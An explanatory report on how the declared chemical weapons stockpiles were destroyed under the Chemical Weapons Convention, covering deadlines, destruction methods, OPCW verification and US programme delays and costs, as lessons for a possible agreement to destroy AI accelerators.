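# Destroying the declared chemical weapons stockpiles: timelines, costs, missed deadlines and what they imply for AI accelerators

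## What did the Convention require, and by when?

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons and obliges its members to destroy any they hold. It opened for signature in January 1993 and entered into force on 29 April 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), a permanent body in The Hague, implements it. *Preventing spread of chemical weapons in an era of rapid technological change* (Clapham and Hotchkiss, 2025), written by two OPCW staff members, lists 193 member states, home to 98 per cent of the world's population. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan are not members.

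Eight members declared chemical arsenals. The treaty required them to destroy the most dangerous weapons by 2007, or by 2012 at the latest. Russia, which had the largest arsenal, finished in 2017. The United States destroyed its last declared munition on 7 July 2023 at a plant in Kentucky. OPCW (2023) put the total destroyed worldwide since 1997 at 72,304.34 tonnes.

An agreement requiring states to destroy AI accelerators, the processors used to train and run AI models, would set a similar task. Inspectors would again have to confirm that states had destroyed their declared items by a fixed date. How useful the chemical weapons record is as a guide depends partly on what the Convention required.

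### The duty to destroy

Under Article I, each member agrees "never under any circumstances" to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons. According to the U.S. government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, this wording rules out even retaliation in kind. The article also requires members to destroy the weapons they have, the plants that made them, and any weapons they abandoned on another member's territory.

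Article II defines chemical weapons broadly to include any toxic chemical or precursor (an ingredient for making one), unless a state holds it for a permitted purpose, such as industry or medicine, in types and quantities that fit that purpose. Munitions specifically designed to release such chemicals also count, even when empty, but an ordinary artillery piece that can fire a gas shell does not.

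According to the OPCW's *Article IV* page, a state must destroy the chemical weapons it owns or possesses, and any in places under its jurisdiction or control, whoever owns them. If it finds more after its first declaration, it must report and destroy those too. It may exempt weapons that it buried on its own territory before 1977, if they are still buried, and weapons dumped at sea before 1985. Separate rules cover deteriorated weapons from before 1946 and weapons that one state abandoned in another.

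Part IV(A) of the Convention's Verification Annex, published on the OPCW's *Declarations* page, defines destruction as a process that converts the chemicals "in an essentially irreversible way" into a form unsuitable for making chemical weapons, and that makes the munitions permanently unusable. According to the U.S. government analysis, the word "essentially" is there because hardly any chemical reaction is strictly irreversible. A state may reuse the scrap metal.

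Part IV(A) then sorts the weapons into three categories, each with its own deadline:

- Category 1 covers weapons based on the chemicals in the treaty's Schedule 1, with their parts. These are mostly agents that states have made as weapons and that have little or no peaceful use, such as mustard and the nerve agents sarin and VX.
- Category 2 covers weapons based on any other chemical, for example phosgene, which industry uses in large quantities.
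- Category 3 covers unfilled munitions and devices, and equipment specifically designed for use with chemical weapons.

States had ten years from the treaty's entry into force to destroy Category 1 weapons and five years, until 29 April 2002, to destroy Categories 2 and 3, which are technically easier to destroy. Nearly all the weapons, by weight, were in Category 1. *Destruction*, by India's national authority for the Convention (NACWC), puts the world total at 70,493 tonnes of Category 1 weapons and 1,811 tonnes of Category 2.

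### The eight possessor states

A possessor state has declared chemical weapons of its own to the OPCW, and its declared stockpile is what it reported. Stockpiles are usually measured in agent tonnes, which are metric tonnes of toxic chemical, excluding the shell, rocket or tank that holds it. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, a Washington research group, puts the number of munitions and containers at 8.6 million.

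Most of the figures below come from *Three Decades of Chemical Weapons Elimination* (Walker, 2019). Paul Walker helped organise a US inspection of a Russian stockpile in 1994 and later coordinated a network of non-governmental groups that follow the treaty.

| Possessor state | Declared agent tonnes | Destruction complete |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | 40,000 | 2017 |
| United States | 27,141 | July 2023 |
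| Syria | 1,308, including precursors | 2015 |
| India | more than 1,000 | 2009 |
| South Korea | about 600 | 2008 |
| Libya | about 26 (Category 1 only) | 2014 (Category 1 only) |
| Albania | 16 | July 2007 |
| Iraq | unknown, in two sealed bunkers | 2017 |

The column adds up to about 2,000 tonnes less than the OPCW's total. Several entries are approximate, Iraq's is missing, and Libya's leaves out its precursor chemicals. South Korea asked for secrecy, so OPCW documents refer to it only as "a State Party".

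Two figures are used for the US stockpile: 28,577 tonnes for the original arsenal and 27,141 tonnes for the amount the United States had to destroy under the Convention. The United States began burning chemical weapons in 1990 and had disposed of the other 1,436 tonnes by the time the treaty entered into force.

On the smaller figure, Russia held about 55 per cent of the world's declared total and the United States about 38 per cent. Walker uses the larger figure and puts their joint share at about 94 per cent. Either way, the other six states together held well under a tenth, so the overall pace of destruction depended on the Russian and American programmes.

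### Who oversees the work

The OPCW has three organs. The Conference of the States Parties, in which every member has a seat, is the highest and makes the most important decisions, including any extension of the final deadline. The Executive Council, a smaller body with members from all regions, reviews each possessor's plans and makes recommendations to the Conference. The Technical Secretariat is the staff of more than 400 people, including the inspectors.

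Within 30 days of joining, a possessor state must declare how much of each chemical it has and exactly where, and submit a general plan for destroying it, with cost estimates. It may then move the weapons out of storage only to a destruction plant, apart from small amounts for permitted purposes such as research. Inspectors check the inventory against the declaration, and the Council checks the plan against the timetable. The state must also submit a detailed plan 60 days before each year of destruction begins and a report within 60 days of its end. Once the last weapon is destroyed, the state has 30 days to certify that destruction is complete.

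### The timetable for Category 1

A possessor state had two years to finish testing its first destruction plant and start destroying Category 1 weapons. Part IV(A) then set minimum shares to be destroyed by deadlines counted from the treaty's entry into force. The tonnages in the table are slightly too high because they apply those shares to the whole of the two large stockpiles, which included a little Category 2 material.

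| Date | Years after entry into force | Minimum share destroyed | Russia, tonnes | United States, tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 April 2000 | 3 | 1% | 400 | 270 |
| 29 April 2002 | 5 | 20% | 8,000 | 5,400 |
| 29 April 2004 | 7 | 45% | 18,000 | 12,200 |
| 29 April 2007 | 10 | 100% | 40,000 | 27,100 |
| 29 April 2012 | 15 | 100%, with the longest possible extension | 40,000 | 27,100 |

These dates were the same for every state. Russia did not ratify the Convention until late 1997, but it got no extra time. Under a principle the drafters called "levelling out", a state with a large stockpile had to destroy more each year than a state with a small one, so that all would finish at the same time. A state that joined after 2007, as Syria did in 2013, instead had to destroy its stockpile "as soon as possible", on a schedule set by the Executive Council.

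The required shares rise steeply towards the end. A state that exactly met the 2004 target would still have had more than half its arsenal to destroy in the last three years. For Russia, that would have meant destroying over 7,000 tonnes a year, or about 20 tonnes a day, compared with 4,000 tonnes a year if the work had been spread evenly over the ten years.

The original plan was for equal steps. The Conference on Disarmament's *Explanatory Note* (1992) on the draft treaty, by the chairman of the negotiations in Geneva, explains why the negotiators dropped them. In February 1992 Russia's foreign minister warned the negotiators that Russia would have serious trouble meeting a ten-year deadline and might be unable to ratify a treaty that contained one. The negotiators kept the ten years but let destruction start later and more slowly, on the understanding that it would speed up afterwards.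 The chairman acknowledged that the drafters had set the new percentages with too little detailed knowledge of Russia's problems. He had sent the Russian authorities a list of questions but had not yet received the answers.

### Why ten years?

The United States and the Soviet Union had already agreed on a ten-year destruction period in bilateral talks that ended in 1980, according to Kenyon's 2000 history, *Chemical Weapons in the Twentieth Century*. States still disagreed about whether to eliminate the stockpiles completely. France wanted states to be able to keep a "security stock" for retaliation as long as some possessors stayed outside the treaty. A US-Soviet agreement of June 1990 provided for cuts to 5,000 agent tonnes each by the end of 2002 and later to 500, after which a special conference would decide about the rest. In May 1991, President George H. W. Bush committed the United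 States unconditionally to destroying all its chemical weapons within ten years of the treaty's entry into force, according to a chronology by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), and proposed that all other states do the same.

Walker writes that the negotiators thought the time allowed, including the possible five extra years, was "more than sufficient", but he judges that they grossly underestimated how complex and costly the work would be. The chairman's note presents the ten years as long-standing consensus, without an engineering estimate to support it. Its reason for not allowing longer is that every extra year would leave other states facing neighbours or rivals who were still armed.

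### The extension rule

That concern also shaped the rule on extensions. The chairman wanted an extension to be possible but unlikely, and considered a plain fifteen-year deadline unacceptable.

A state that expected to miss an intermediate target could request an extension, but had to do so at least 180 days before the deadline. The extension did not change the next target, so a state granted more time to reach 20 per cent still had to reach a cumulative 45 per cent by April 2004.

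To extend the ten-year deadline itself, a state had to apply by 29 April 2006, giving its reasons, the length of the extension it wanted and a detailed plan for the remaining work. The Council would make a recommendation and set conditions, and the Conference would decide. Any extension had to be the minimum necessary, and during it the state had to report every 90 days instead of once a year. No extension could go beyond 29 April 2012, fifteen years after entry into force. The Conference granted extensions, and in December 2011 it had to decide what to do about states that would miss even the 2012 deadline.

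Part IV(A) does not cover that situation and sets no penalty for a missed deadline, so only the treaty's general provisions on compliance apply. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), these allow the OPCW to ask a member to correct the problem within a set time, suspend some of its rights, recommend collective measures including sanctions, or refer a serious case to the United Nations.

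### Who pays, and which methods are allowed

Each possessor state pays for destroying its own weapons. It also pays for the OPCW's verification of their storage and destruction, unless the Executive Council decides otherwise. Two states could save money by inspecting each other under an agreement that met the Convention's standards. The OPCW would then carry out only complementary checks, and all members would share the cost of those. Other governments may help with destruction, and Article IV obliges members to cooperate with any state that asks for information or assistance on destruction methods. Russia, short of money in the 1990s, came to rely on foreign contributions.

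The Convention lets each state choose how to destroy its weapons, provided that it uses specially designated and properly equipped facilities and that inspectors can verify the process. But it forbids dumping weapons in any body of water, burying them on land and burning them in open pits, all of which were common practice until the 1970s.

Each state also applies its own national standards for safety and emissions, and Article IV requires it to give "the highest priority" to protecting people and the environment. The treaty thus set a fixed deadline but ranked safety first, under standards that could tighten while the work was under way. Kenyon observed in 2000 that rising environmental standards had made destruction dramatically more difficult and expensive in recent years, long after the ten-year figure was settled.

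It is not always clear whether the Convention permits a method. Iraq filled its two bunkers of chemical weapons with concrete because going inside was too dangerous. The OPCW approved this as destruction, but Walker reports continuing discussion about whether it is irreversible and whether it amounts to land burial, which the Convention prohibits.

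## How is a chemical weapon destroyed, and how do inspectors confirm it?

In July 2023, the United States destroyed its last declared chemical munition, an M55 rocket filled with the nerve agent sarin. The army depot at Blue Grass, Kentucky, had held 51,740 of these sarin rockets and 17,739 M55s filled with VX, according to PEO ACWA's *Blue Grass Chemical Agent-Destruction Pilot Plant Overview* (2026). PEO ACWA is the office behind the Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives (ACWA) programme, which destroyed the last tenth of the US stockpile, in Colorado and Kentucky.

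An M55 rocket has an aluminium warhead that holds the agent, a fuze and a bursting charge. Behind it is a steel motor packed with propellant, and the whole rocket sits in a fibreglass tube used for both shipping and firing. The agent, explosives, metal and packaging need different treatment, so much of the work is taking the rocket apart without spilling the sarin or setting off the explosives or propellant.

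### From the bunker to the cutting machine

Captions to army footage, published by the US military's media service DVIDS on the day the last rocket was destroyed, describe how an M55 rocket moves through the Blue Grass plant. A truck brings the rockets from their storage bunker in a closed container designed to hold any leak. Workers test the air inside for chemical agent before opening the door.

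If the test finds agent, workers in protective suits have to open the container in a separate area, find the leaking rocket and seal it in an outer case. The National Research Council's *Interim Design Assessment for the Blue Grass Chemical Agent Destruction Pilot Plant* (2005) reported that 91 sarin rockets at the depot had already leaked and were stored in such cases.

Workers unpack the sound rockets by hand, scan each one for leaks with a machine much like an X-ray, and place it on a conveyor. Robots then take over, in rooms designed to contain an explosion. One robot sets the rocket in a cutting machine, which cuts through the firing tube and then separates the warhead from the motor. The tube and motor go into boxes. The warhead moves to another room, where a machine punches holes in it and drains the sarin for treatment. A robot then seals the drained warhead in a container and labels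 it.

The early design would have cut each rocket into nine pieces and dissolved the propellant and explosives in a caustic solution. The National Research Council pointed out that the propellant had briefly caught fire in such a solution when aluminium was present, so the machines would have had to keep warhead pieces apart from motor pieces. The plant that was built kept each motor whole and sent it elsewhere for destruction.

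### Burning the agent or neutralising it

*Critical evaluation of proven chemical weapon destruction technologies*, a technical report by the international chemists' union IUPAC, argues that destroying chemical agents is no different in principle from destroying other chemicals of similar toxicity. The US programme used two main methods, incineration and neutralisation.

Incineration was the first method used. The National Academies' *Experience at JACADS with Mustard Munitions* describes the standard design, which the army first used at its plant on Johnston Atoll in the Pacific. The design separated munitions into four streams, each with its own furnace: liquid agent, explosives and propellant, contaminated metal, and packaging.

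A rocket produced only two streams, the drained agent and the cut-up rocket. After draining the warhead, the incineration plants cut the rocket into eight pieces with a hydraulic guillotine, as the National Academies describe. The pieces dropped into a furnace that burned the explosives and leftover agent and decontaminated the metal. Operators controlled the feed so that the fuze was never in the same section of the furnace as the bursting charge or the propellant. The plants burned the drained agent in a separate furnace. At Anniston, Alabama, the furnace for liquid VX ran at 2,700 degrees Fahrenheit (about 1,480°C), according to Army Chemical Review, and managers had to show that the plant destroyed 99.9999 per cent of the nerve agent.

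Neutralisation destroys an agent by chemical reaction, usually with water or a caustic solution, and can meet the same standard. The National Research Council's *Using Supercritical Water Oxidation to Treat Hydrolysate from VX Neutralization* (1998) describes army tests on VX in which the reaction destroyed more than 99.9999 per cent of the agent and left a solution 40,000 times less toxic.

The two methods differ more in what they leave behind. Incineration leaves solid residues, scrap metal and exhaust gas that the plant has to clean. Neutralisation leaves a liquid called hydrolysate. The hydrolysate from VX is strongly caustic, and the *Review of the U.S. Army Proposal for Off-Site Treatment and Disposal*, a report to Congress, found that a spill would be about as dangerous as one of any other highly corrosive liquid. VX hydrolysate also contains compounds that could in theory be used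 to make new nerve agent.

| Part of the M55 | At an incineration plant | At Blue Grass |
|---|---|---|
| Sarin | Burned in a liquid incinerator | Neutralised; hydrolysate shipped to a waste plant near Port Arthur, Texas |
| Warhead, with fuze and bursting charge | Cut up and burned in a furnace | Drained, stored, then destroyed in a detonation chamber on site |
| Motor and propellant | Cut up and burned in the same furnace | Shipped to Anniston and destroyed in a detonation chamber |
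| Firing tube | Cut up and burned with the rocket | Boxed and shipped for disposal |

The detonation chamber in the table is a closed, heated vessel in which munitions explode or burn. Blue Grass also used one for weapons that its main plant could not handle, because neutralisation requires removing the agent from the munition. Mustard agent often thickens into a gel over decades in storage. Many of the depot's 15,492 mustard shells contained solidified agent, so the plant put all of them through the chamber. It also used the chamber for some leaking and damaged rockets.

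The army turned to neutralisation at its later sites mainly because of local opposition to incinerators, but the liquid this produced, called hydrolysate, still needed a second treatment. The plant at Pueblo, Colorado, used microbes to digest most of its hydrolysate. Blue Grass planned to use supercritical water oxidation, which breaks down organic compounds in very hot water under high pressure. The National Academies' *Review Criteria for Successful Treatment of Hydrolysate* (2015) advised the programme to also work out the rules for shipping the liquid off site in case the equipment failed, and Blue Grass eventually did ship it.

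The leftover parts took longer to destroy than the weapons. The *Program Executive Office, Assembled Chemical Weapons Alternatives Overview* (2026) records that Anniston destroyed 68,757 rocket motors from Kentucky between March 2022 and April 2025. Blue Grass destroyed its last drained warhead on 11 September 2025, more than two years after the last rocket. The programme expects to finish closing both plants in fiscal year 2028.

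### When does a weapon count as destroyed?

A crushed and heated warhead clearly meets the Convention's definition of destruction. Hydrolysate is a less clear case, because the definition requires the chemicals to end up in a form unsuitable for making weapons.

Hydrolysate fails the test on a strict reading. The National Research Council took this view of VX hydrolysate in a 1998 report, because the liquid contained compounds that the Convention lists as precursors. The army had to destroy those compounds as well to meet its treaty obligations, since someone who recovered them might be able to convert them back into nerve agent.

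Russia's plant at Maradykovsky neutralised nerve agent inside the bomb casings. Thränert and Tucker (2007) wrote in *Freeing the World of Chemical Weapons* that the product, known as reaction mass, could theoretically be turned back into agent, so the process would be irreversible only after a second step. For that step, Russia planned to burn the reaction mass in incinerators on the site.

The practical counterargument is that the first stage of destruction removes most of the weapon's military value, because a state with a tank of hydrolysate has no usable weapon. To get one, it would have to extract the right compounds from a corrosive mixture and then rebuild the agent, all while inspectors were watching.

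Whether neutralised agent counted as destroyed mattered because the Convention's deadlines require set percentages of a stockpile to be destroyed. Russia reported in April 2007 that it had destroyed 20 per cent of its stockpile. All three plants it had opened by then used neutralisation as the first stage, and according to Thränert and Tucker, the second stage at two of them, Gorny and Kambarka, was still unresolved. If the count had included only fully treated agent, Russia's total would presumably have been much lower.

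The United States had a similar problem at Newport, Indiana, where the army neutralised VX from bulk containers. The army had planned to treat the hydrolysate on site but decided this was too expensive and sent it to an incinerator in Texas. Protests and a lawsuit stopped the shipments after two months, leaving the plant with hydrolysate and, for a time, no agreed place to treat it.

On 7 July 2023, at the end of the American programme, the OPCW confirmed that all declared stockpiles had been "irreversibly destroyed". It added that it would keep monitoring the closure of the two American plants and the disposal of their waste. Thousands of drained warheads with traces of nerve agent were still in storage at Blue Grass. PEO ACWA classed them as contaminated waste, but OPCW inspectors tracked them until they were destroyed because they were parts of chemical weapons.

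The United States thus got credit for destruction before the last residue was gone, but it remained subject to inspection. That seems a reasonable compromise if the inspectors stay until the end, though an announced completion date can come years before the physical work is over.

### Rehearsals in 1989 and 1990

The United States and the Soviet Union tried out the main elements of verification before the Convention existed. On 23 September 1989, in Jackson Hole, Wyoming, their foreign ministers signed a memorandum on exchanging data about their chemical weapons and letting each other check it. The text appears in the U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency's *Agreement Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics* (1990), alongside the destruction agreement the two countries signed in June 1990.

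The memorandum had two phases. In the first, each side told the other its total tonnage, the types of agent and the locations of its storage, production and destruction sites, and allowed visits to some of them. It could temporarily withhold some storage locations for security reasons. In the second, each side had to provide a detailed inventory of every storage site and its preliminary destruction plans, and the other could send inspectors to check the figures. According to FAS, the first phase ended in 1990. The second took place in 1994 and included five inspections by each country. That was too late to influence the wording of the Convention, but it gave future inspectors some practice.

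The June 1990 agreement on destruction called for inspection of destruction plants through the "continuous presence of inspectors and continuous monitoring with on-site instruments", and the Convention uses almost the same wording. Each side could also inspect a storage site that the other had reported empty. The two governments were to exchange plans for the coming year every November and reports on the previous year every April.

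The earlier agreement differed from the Convention in two important ways. Each government judged the other's compliance from its own inspectors' reports, whereas the Convention gave the inspections to the OPCW. And if one side fell behind, the other did not have to destroy its weapons any faster than that side did. The Convention does not tie one state's obligations to another's progress.

Experience from the two agreements partly shaped how states declare weapons to the OPCW and how the OPCW verifies their destruction, according to *Celebrating a milestone*, which the Stockholm research institute SIPRI published when Russia finished destroying its declared stockpile in 2017.

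### Counting the weapons in storage

Verifying an M55 rocket begins with the state's declaration. Under Part IV(A) of the OPCW's verification rules, the state lists each type of munition at each storage site, with its size, the number of items and the nominal weight of chemical in each. It also supplies each site's coordinates and a map showing every bunker.

The declared tonnage of a munition is therefore a count multiplied by a standard weight. This makes the declaration practical to prepare and check, because nobody has to open 51,740 rockets to measure what is in them. The figure will not exactly match the contents of old rockets, some of which have leaked.

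Inspectors arrive soon after the declaration to confirm the types and numbers of munitions and the identity of the chemicals. They seal the stores during the count so that nobody can remove anything unnoticed, and normally take the seals off when the count is complete.

From then on, inspectors check whether anything has been removed. The Technical Secretariat chooses each site in a way the state cannot predict and gives 48 hours' notice. On arrival, the inspectors receive a list of what each building should contain. They can count everything on the site, everything in buildings they pick, or every munition of a particular type.

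Inspectors can also select individual munitions for sampling and attach a unique tag to each that shows any attempt to remove or alter it. Sampling can wait until the munition reaches the destruction plant, but must take place before destruction operations end. For an M55 rocket, waiting avoids drilling into a live weapon in a bunker. Since the state does not choose which rockets are tagged, it would risk getting caught if it declared dummies filled with something harmless.

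The state may continue routine maintenance under monitoring, but it may not replace the agent or the munition bodies. Inspections continue until the Secretariat has confirmed that the site is empty, which took 26 years for the Kentucky rockets. By mid-2007 the OPCW had carried out 354 inspections at 36 storage sites worldwide, according to Thränert and Tucker.

### Agreeing on a plan before the plant starts

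A destruction plant is too complex to inspect without preparation. The state must first give the Secretariat design and piping drawings, flow rates, temperatures and pressures, the plant's capacity for each type of weapon, and a description of the end products and where they will go. Inspectors can then work out where a weapon might go missing and which readings would reveal it. If the design would make verification difficult, the Secretariat can raise this with the state.

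Part IV(A) sets the order of the next steps:

| Minimum time before destruction begins | Step |
|---|---|
| 270 days | The Secretariat sends the state a draft inspection plan |
| 240 days | The Secretariat makes its first visit to the plant |
| 180 days | The Executive Council finishes reviewing the agreed plan |
| 60 days | Inspectors gain access to test their instruments and make a final engineering review |

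Each plant also needs a facility agreement, a contract between the OPCW and the state that sets out the site's inspection procedures. At Pueblo, a single system for blowing up problem munitions had its own agreement, which the OPCW's *Modifications to the Facility Agreement* (2018) revised.

States did not always follow the sequence. Maradykovsky began operating in September 2006, but OPCW (2007) did not report the end of negotiations with Russia on the plant's verification plan and facility agreement until April 2007. The Executive Council had still not approved either document. Inspectors were already verifying the stockpile at the plant, but they had started before the rules for their work were settled.

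### Inside the plant

The OPCW's *Model Facility Agreement for Chemical Weapons Destruction Facilities* (2000) gives the standard terms for these contracts. Inspectors stay at the plant for as long as it is destroying weapons. They can follow an M55 through each stage:

- At least four hours before a shipment leaves storage, the state tells the team leader in writing what is in it, when it will arrive and whether it includes any tagged munitions.
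- Inspectors may seal the transport container when it reaches the plant. The seal stays on until workers open the container, when the inspectors can check its contents against the paperwork.
- They count the rockets going into the destruction area and may select more of them for sampling.
- During treatment they can check working conditions such as temperature and pressure, and ask for samples from agreed points in the process.
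- At the end they check how much agent remains in the waste, and confirm that the metal parts are too damaged to use again.

Much of this happens in rooms that people cannot safely enter. At Blue Grass, closed-circuit cameras covered the cutting and draining of the rockets. If both sides agree, inspectors may use the plant's own instruments, with protection against tampering, or they may have the OPCW's instruments installed. They can also seal points around the plant and search vehicles leaving it, to guard against someone diverting agent before it reaches the reactor or furnace.

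The state keeps considerable control over the inspection. Inspectors may not operate any equipment, and they speak to plant staff only through an official representative. They need the state's consent for additional instruments. The state can refuse an activity on safety grounds, but it has to explain why and offer another way to get the same information. The refusal goes into the inspection report. The team takes photographs with an instant camera and takes every picture twice.

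The last step is to reconcile the figures. At the end of each active phase of destruction, inspectors count the weapons that have left storage and verify the number still there. The two numbers should add up to the declared stock, and the number that left storage should match the number that went through the plant. A missing rocket should therefore show up as a discrepancy, even if nobody saw it leave. The Secretariat then confirms the state's report of how much it has destroyed.

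OPCW (2017) reported that Kizner, the last Russian plant to finish, destroyed almost 2,187,000 munitions holding more than 5,745 tonnes of agent in under four years, or more than 1,500 munitions a day. At such rates inspectors can sample only a small fraction of the weapons, so confidence in their destruction depends on the counts, the instruments and the inspectors' constant presence.

### How many inspectors did it take?

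The OPCW spent most of its inspection effort keeping inspectors constantly present while weapons were destroyed. Thränert and Tucker report that in 2005 inspectors spent 15,519 days verifying destruction and 2,651 days at industrial sites. Verifying destruction therefore took about 85 per cent of the combined total, the equivalent of 43 inspectors on duty every day of the year.

More plants were due to open, and the OPCW did not expect to be able to hire many more people. It reduced the standard team from eleven inspectors to five, used more remote recording devices, simplified its reports and hired some inspectors on temporary contracts. These changes saved the equivalent of more than 40 posts.

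Russia and the United States supported these changes, which reduced their verification costs. Even so, a team of five could do much of the old team's work if instruments recorded the process and the plant ran predictably.

### The factories

States could replace the weapons they destroyed if their factories could start up again, so the Convention also required them to destroy their production facilities or convert them to peaceful use. Thränert and Tucker write that twelve states had declared 65 facilities by mid-2007. Of these, 42 had been destroyed and 19 converted, and the other four were due to be destroyed or converted by the end of 2008. The number declared eventually reached 97 as more states joined the Convention.

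Many of the declared chemical weapons factories were historical, and some had stopped production in the early 1950s. France, Britain and China declared factories but no stockpile. Japan declared the plant where the Aum Shinrikyo cult made the sarin for its 1995 attack on the Tokyo subway.

Conversion let a state keep a useful building. Libya got the OPCW's permission to turn its factory at Rabta into a pharmaceutical plant. But a converted plant might be easier to return to weapons production than a demolished one would be to rebuild, so the OPCW planned to keep monitoring converted sites for several years. By July 2007 its inspectors had made 384 visits to production facilities, slightly more than to weapons storage sites.

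## Why did the first 90 per cent of the US stockpile take until 2012?

In November 1985, more than seven years before the United States signed the Convention, Congress ordered the Defense Department to destroy the country's chemical weapons by 30 September 1994. The department gave the job to the army, which expected it to cost $1.7 billion. The weapons were at nine sites, eight in the continental United States and one on Johnston Atoll. Seven of the sites held about 90 per cent of the agent, and the army did not finish destroying the weapons at the last of these seven until January 2012.

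The fullest record of the delays comes from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. GAO published more than 25 reports on the destruction programme between 1990 and 2004. The table's planned dates come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (1991), and its tonnages come from GAO's *Chemical Weapons* (2003), converted from short tons.

| Site | Method | Agent tonnes | Planned in 1991 | Started | Finished |
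|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Johnston Atoll | Incineration | 1,840 | 1990–1995 | 1990 | November 2000 |
| Tooele, Utah | Incineration | 12,350 | 1994–1999 | August 1996 | January 2012 |
| Anniston, Alabama | Incineration | 2,040 | 1996–1999 | 2003 | 2011 |
| Umatilla, Oregon | Incineration | 3,370 | 1996–1999 | 2004 | 2011 |
| Pine Bluff, Arkansas | Incineration | 3,490 | 1996–1999 | 2005 | 2010 |
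| Aberdeen, Maryland | Neutralisation | 1,470 | 1997–1998 | April 2003 | February 2006 |
| Newport, Indiana | Neutralisation | 1,150 | 1997–1998 | 2005 | 2008 |

The plants opened late and ran slowly, though how much each problem contributed to the delay varied by site. Tooele, which held more than two fifths of the stockpile, opened about two and a half years behind the 1991 schedule but then ran for over fifteen years instead of five. Anniston, Umatilla and Pine Bluff opened seven to nine years late, then took five to eight years to do work that the army had expected to finish in about three.

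### What the official estimates covered

| Date of estimate | Cost | Planned finish | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | $1.7 billion | September 1994 | Destroying the stockpile at nine sites |
| 1988 | $3.1 billion | April 1997 | Nine sites, with $114 million for emergency preparedness |
| April 1991 | $6.5 billion | July 1999 | Nine sites, with $337 million for emergency preparedness |
| February 1996 | $12.4 billion | December 2004 | Nine sites, with about $1 billion for emergency preparedness |
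| 1998 | $15 billion | November 2005, for the seven sites | The whole programme, including work outside the stockpile |
| 2001 | $24 billion | May 2011, for the seven sites | The whole programme |
| 2005 | $32 billion | June 2017, for the seven sites | The whole programme |

The estimates up to 1996 cover roughly the same work. Army officials told GAO that the 1988 estimate was low because the programme was at an early stage. The Army had only just built the first plant, on Johnston Atoll, and had not yet run it. By April 1991 it had raised the construction estimate from $294 million to $741 million. The estimate for "systemisation" (the months of testing equipment and training staff before a plant receives live agent) had nearly quadrupled to $421 million.

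From 1998 the cost totals cover more work. GAO's *Chemical Weapons Disposal* (2000) lists five parts of the programme: destroying the stockpile, preparing nearby communities for accidents, developing neutralisation for Aberdeen and Newport, finding alternatives to incineration for complete munitions, and dealing with chemical weapons material outside the stockpile, such as old factories and recovered shells. The $15 billion estimate did not allow for likely delays in Kentucky and Colorado, and the army could not reliably estimate the cost of cleaning and closing its plants.

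*Chemical Weapons and Materiel* (Hinton, 1997), testimony by a senior GAO official, gave a much larger combined estimate of $27.6 billion. More than half of that was for material outside the stockpile, mostly weapons buried at old military sites, which the army expected to spend until 2033 digging up and destroying. The later programme committed only to identifying and locating buried weapons, which is presumably why the 1998 total was so much lower.

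The 1998 and 2001 estimates are easier to compare, and the $9 billion increase between them came mainly from longer schedules, since a plant costs money for every month it stays open. The 2001 estimate was still based on incineration at Pueblo and Blue Grass, because the Defense Department had not yet chosen a technology for those sites.

These figures include inflation. GAO's *Chemical Demilitarization* (2007) gives the army's totals in "then-year" dollars, which count each year's spending at that year's expected prices, and GAO's earlier reports don't convert the army's totals to constant prices either. But inflation explains only a small part of the growth. US consumer prices rose by about 80 per cent between 1985 and 2005, while the estimate rose nearly nineteenfold, partly because it came to cover more work.

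### A plant at every site

In 1986 the army gave Congress three options: move all the weapons to one site, move them to two regional sites, or build a plant at each site where they were stored. In February 1988 it chose to build at every site because it considered moving the weapons too dangerous.

Congress then made that choice very hard to reverse. It had already barred shipments of chemical weapons to Blue Grass, and its defence act for 1991 prohibited the army from even studying the movement of chemical munitions. The broadest ban followed in October 1994. The United States Code's *Chemical and Biological Warfare Program* (1994) forbids the Secretary of Defense to move any stockpile munition out of the state where it was on 5 October 1994, or to bring one into a state from elsewhere.

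The army had to obtain permits, train staff, test equipment and prepare the neighbours separately at each site. It also could not spread the cost of a plant over other work, because the United States Code's *Destruction of existing stockpile of lethal chemical agents and munitions* allowed the plants to destroy only the stockpile that existed in November 1985. In some places, chemical material outside the stockpile therefore needed a separate operation next door.

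Hinton reported that merging sites could save up to $2.6 billion in construction and operating costs, but only if the army combined at least three sites, found cheaper transport containers and kept emergency costs down. Transport and emergency planning would have offset part of the saving. He expected consolidation to lengthen the schedule, and the Defense Department advised against it.

The transport ban therefore probably raised the cost, but it is doubtful that it delayed the finish. Tooele was the last of the seven sites to finish even though it handled only the weapons already in Utah. Shipping more weapons there would hardly have sped up the work unless the army had also built much more capacity at the site.

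### The dispute over incineration

The army had tried both neutralisation and incineration before Congress set its deadline. Between 1973 and 1976 it neutralised about 3,800 tonnes of nerve agent in Utah and Colorado, but found the process hard to reproduce consistently and therefore hard to automate. Consultants concluded in a 1982 study that incineration would be cheaper, and the National Research Council endorsed incineration in 1984.

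Many people near the depots opposed having an incinerator nearby. They had some evidence that chemical agent could escape, because the plant on Johnston Atoll released a very small amount through its stack in 1990 and 11.6 milligrams during maintenance in 1994. The 1990 release was below the permitted concentration, and GAO reported in 2007 that no accident in the programme had killed anyone or caused an environmental catastrophe. But the army needed the states' agreement as well as a good safety record.

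Each plant required state environmental permits. The states had different rules, for example on how many trial burns a furnace had to pass, and sometimes changed them during an application. Several changed the scope of the required health risk assessment when the work was well advanced. Utah also required the Tooele plant to run at reduced capacity for six months each time it switched to a new agent, while officials studied the test data.

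The army repeatedly allowed too little time for this process. Its schedule for Anniston had one month of slack, but by March 1997 the permit it had expected by September 1996 was running about eight months late. Within a year of the army's February 1996 schedule, construction had slipped by six months at Anniston, nine at Pine Bluff and four at Umatilla.

Standard national rules might have helped. The Defense Department wanted Congress to consider them, but Hinton expected the states, local communities and environmental groups to oppose them.

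Congress responded to the opposition by telling the army, in the 1993 defence act, to report on other technologies. In 1994 the army began developing neutralisation for Aberdeen and Newport. These were the simplest sites, since each held one type of agent in large steel "ton containers", with no explosives to remove. Congress then suspended planning for incinerators at Pueblo and Blue Grass. Hinton warned that regulators elsewhere might delay permits until they saw the results.

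By 2000 the dispute had delayed all five sites but changed the method at only two. Maryland and Indiana had agreed to test neutralisation, while Alabama, Arkansas and Oregon had accepted incineration.

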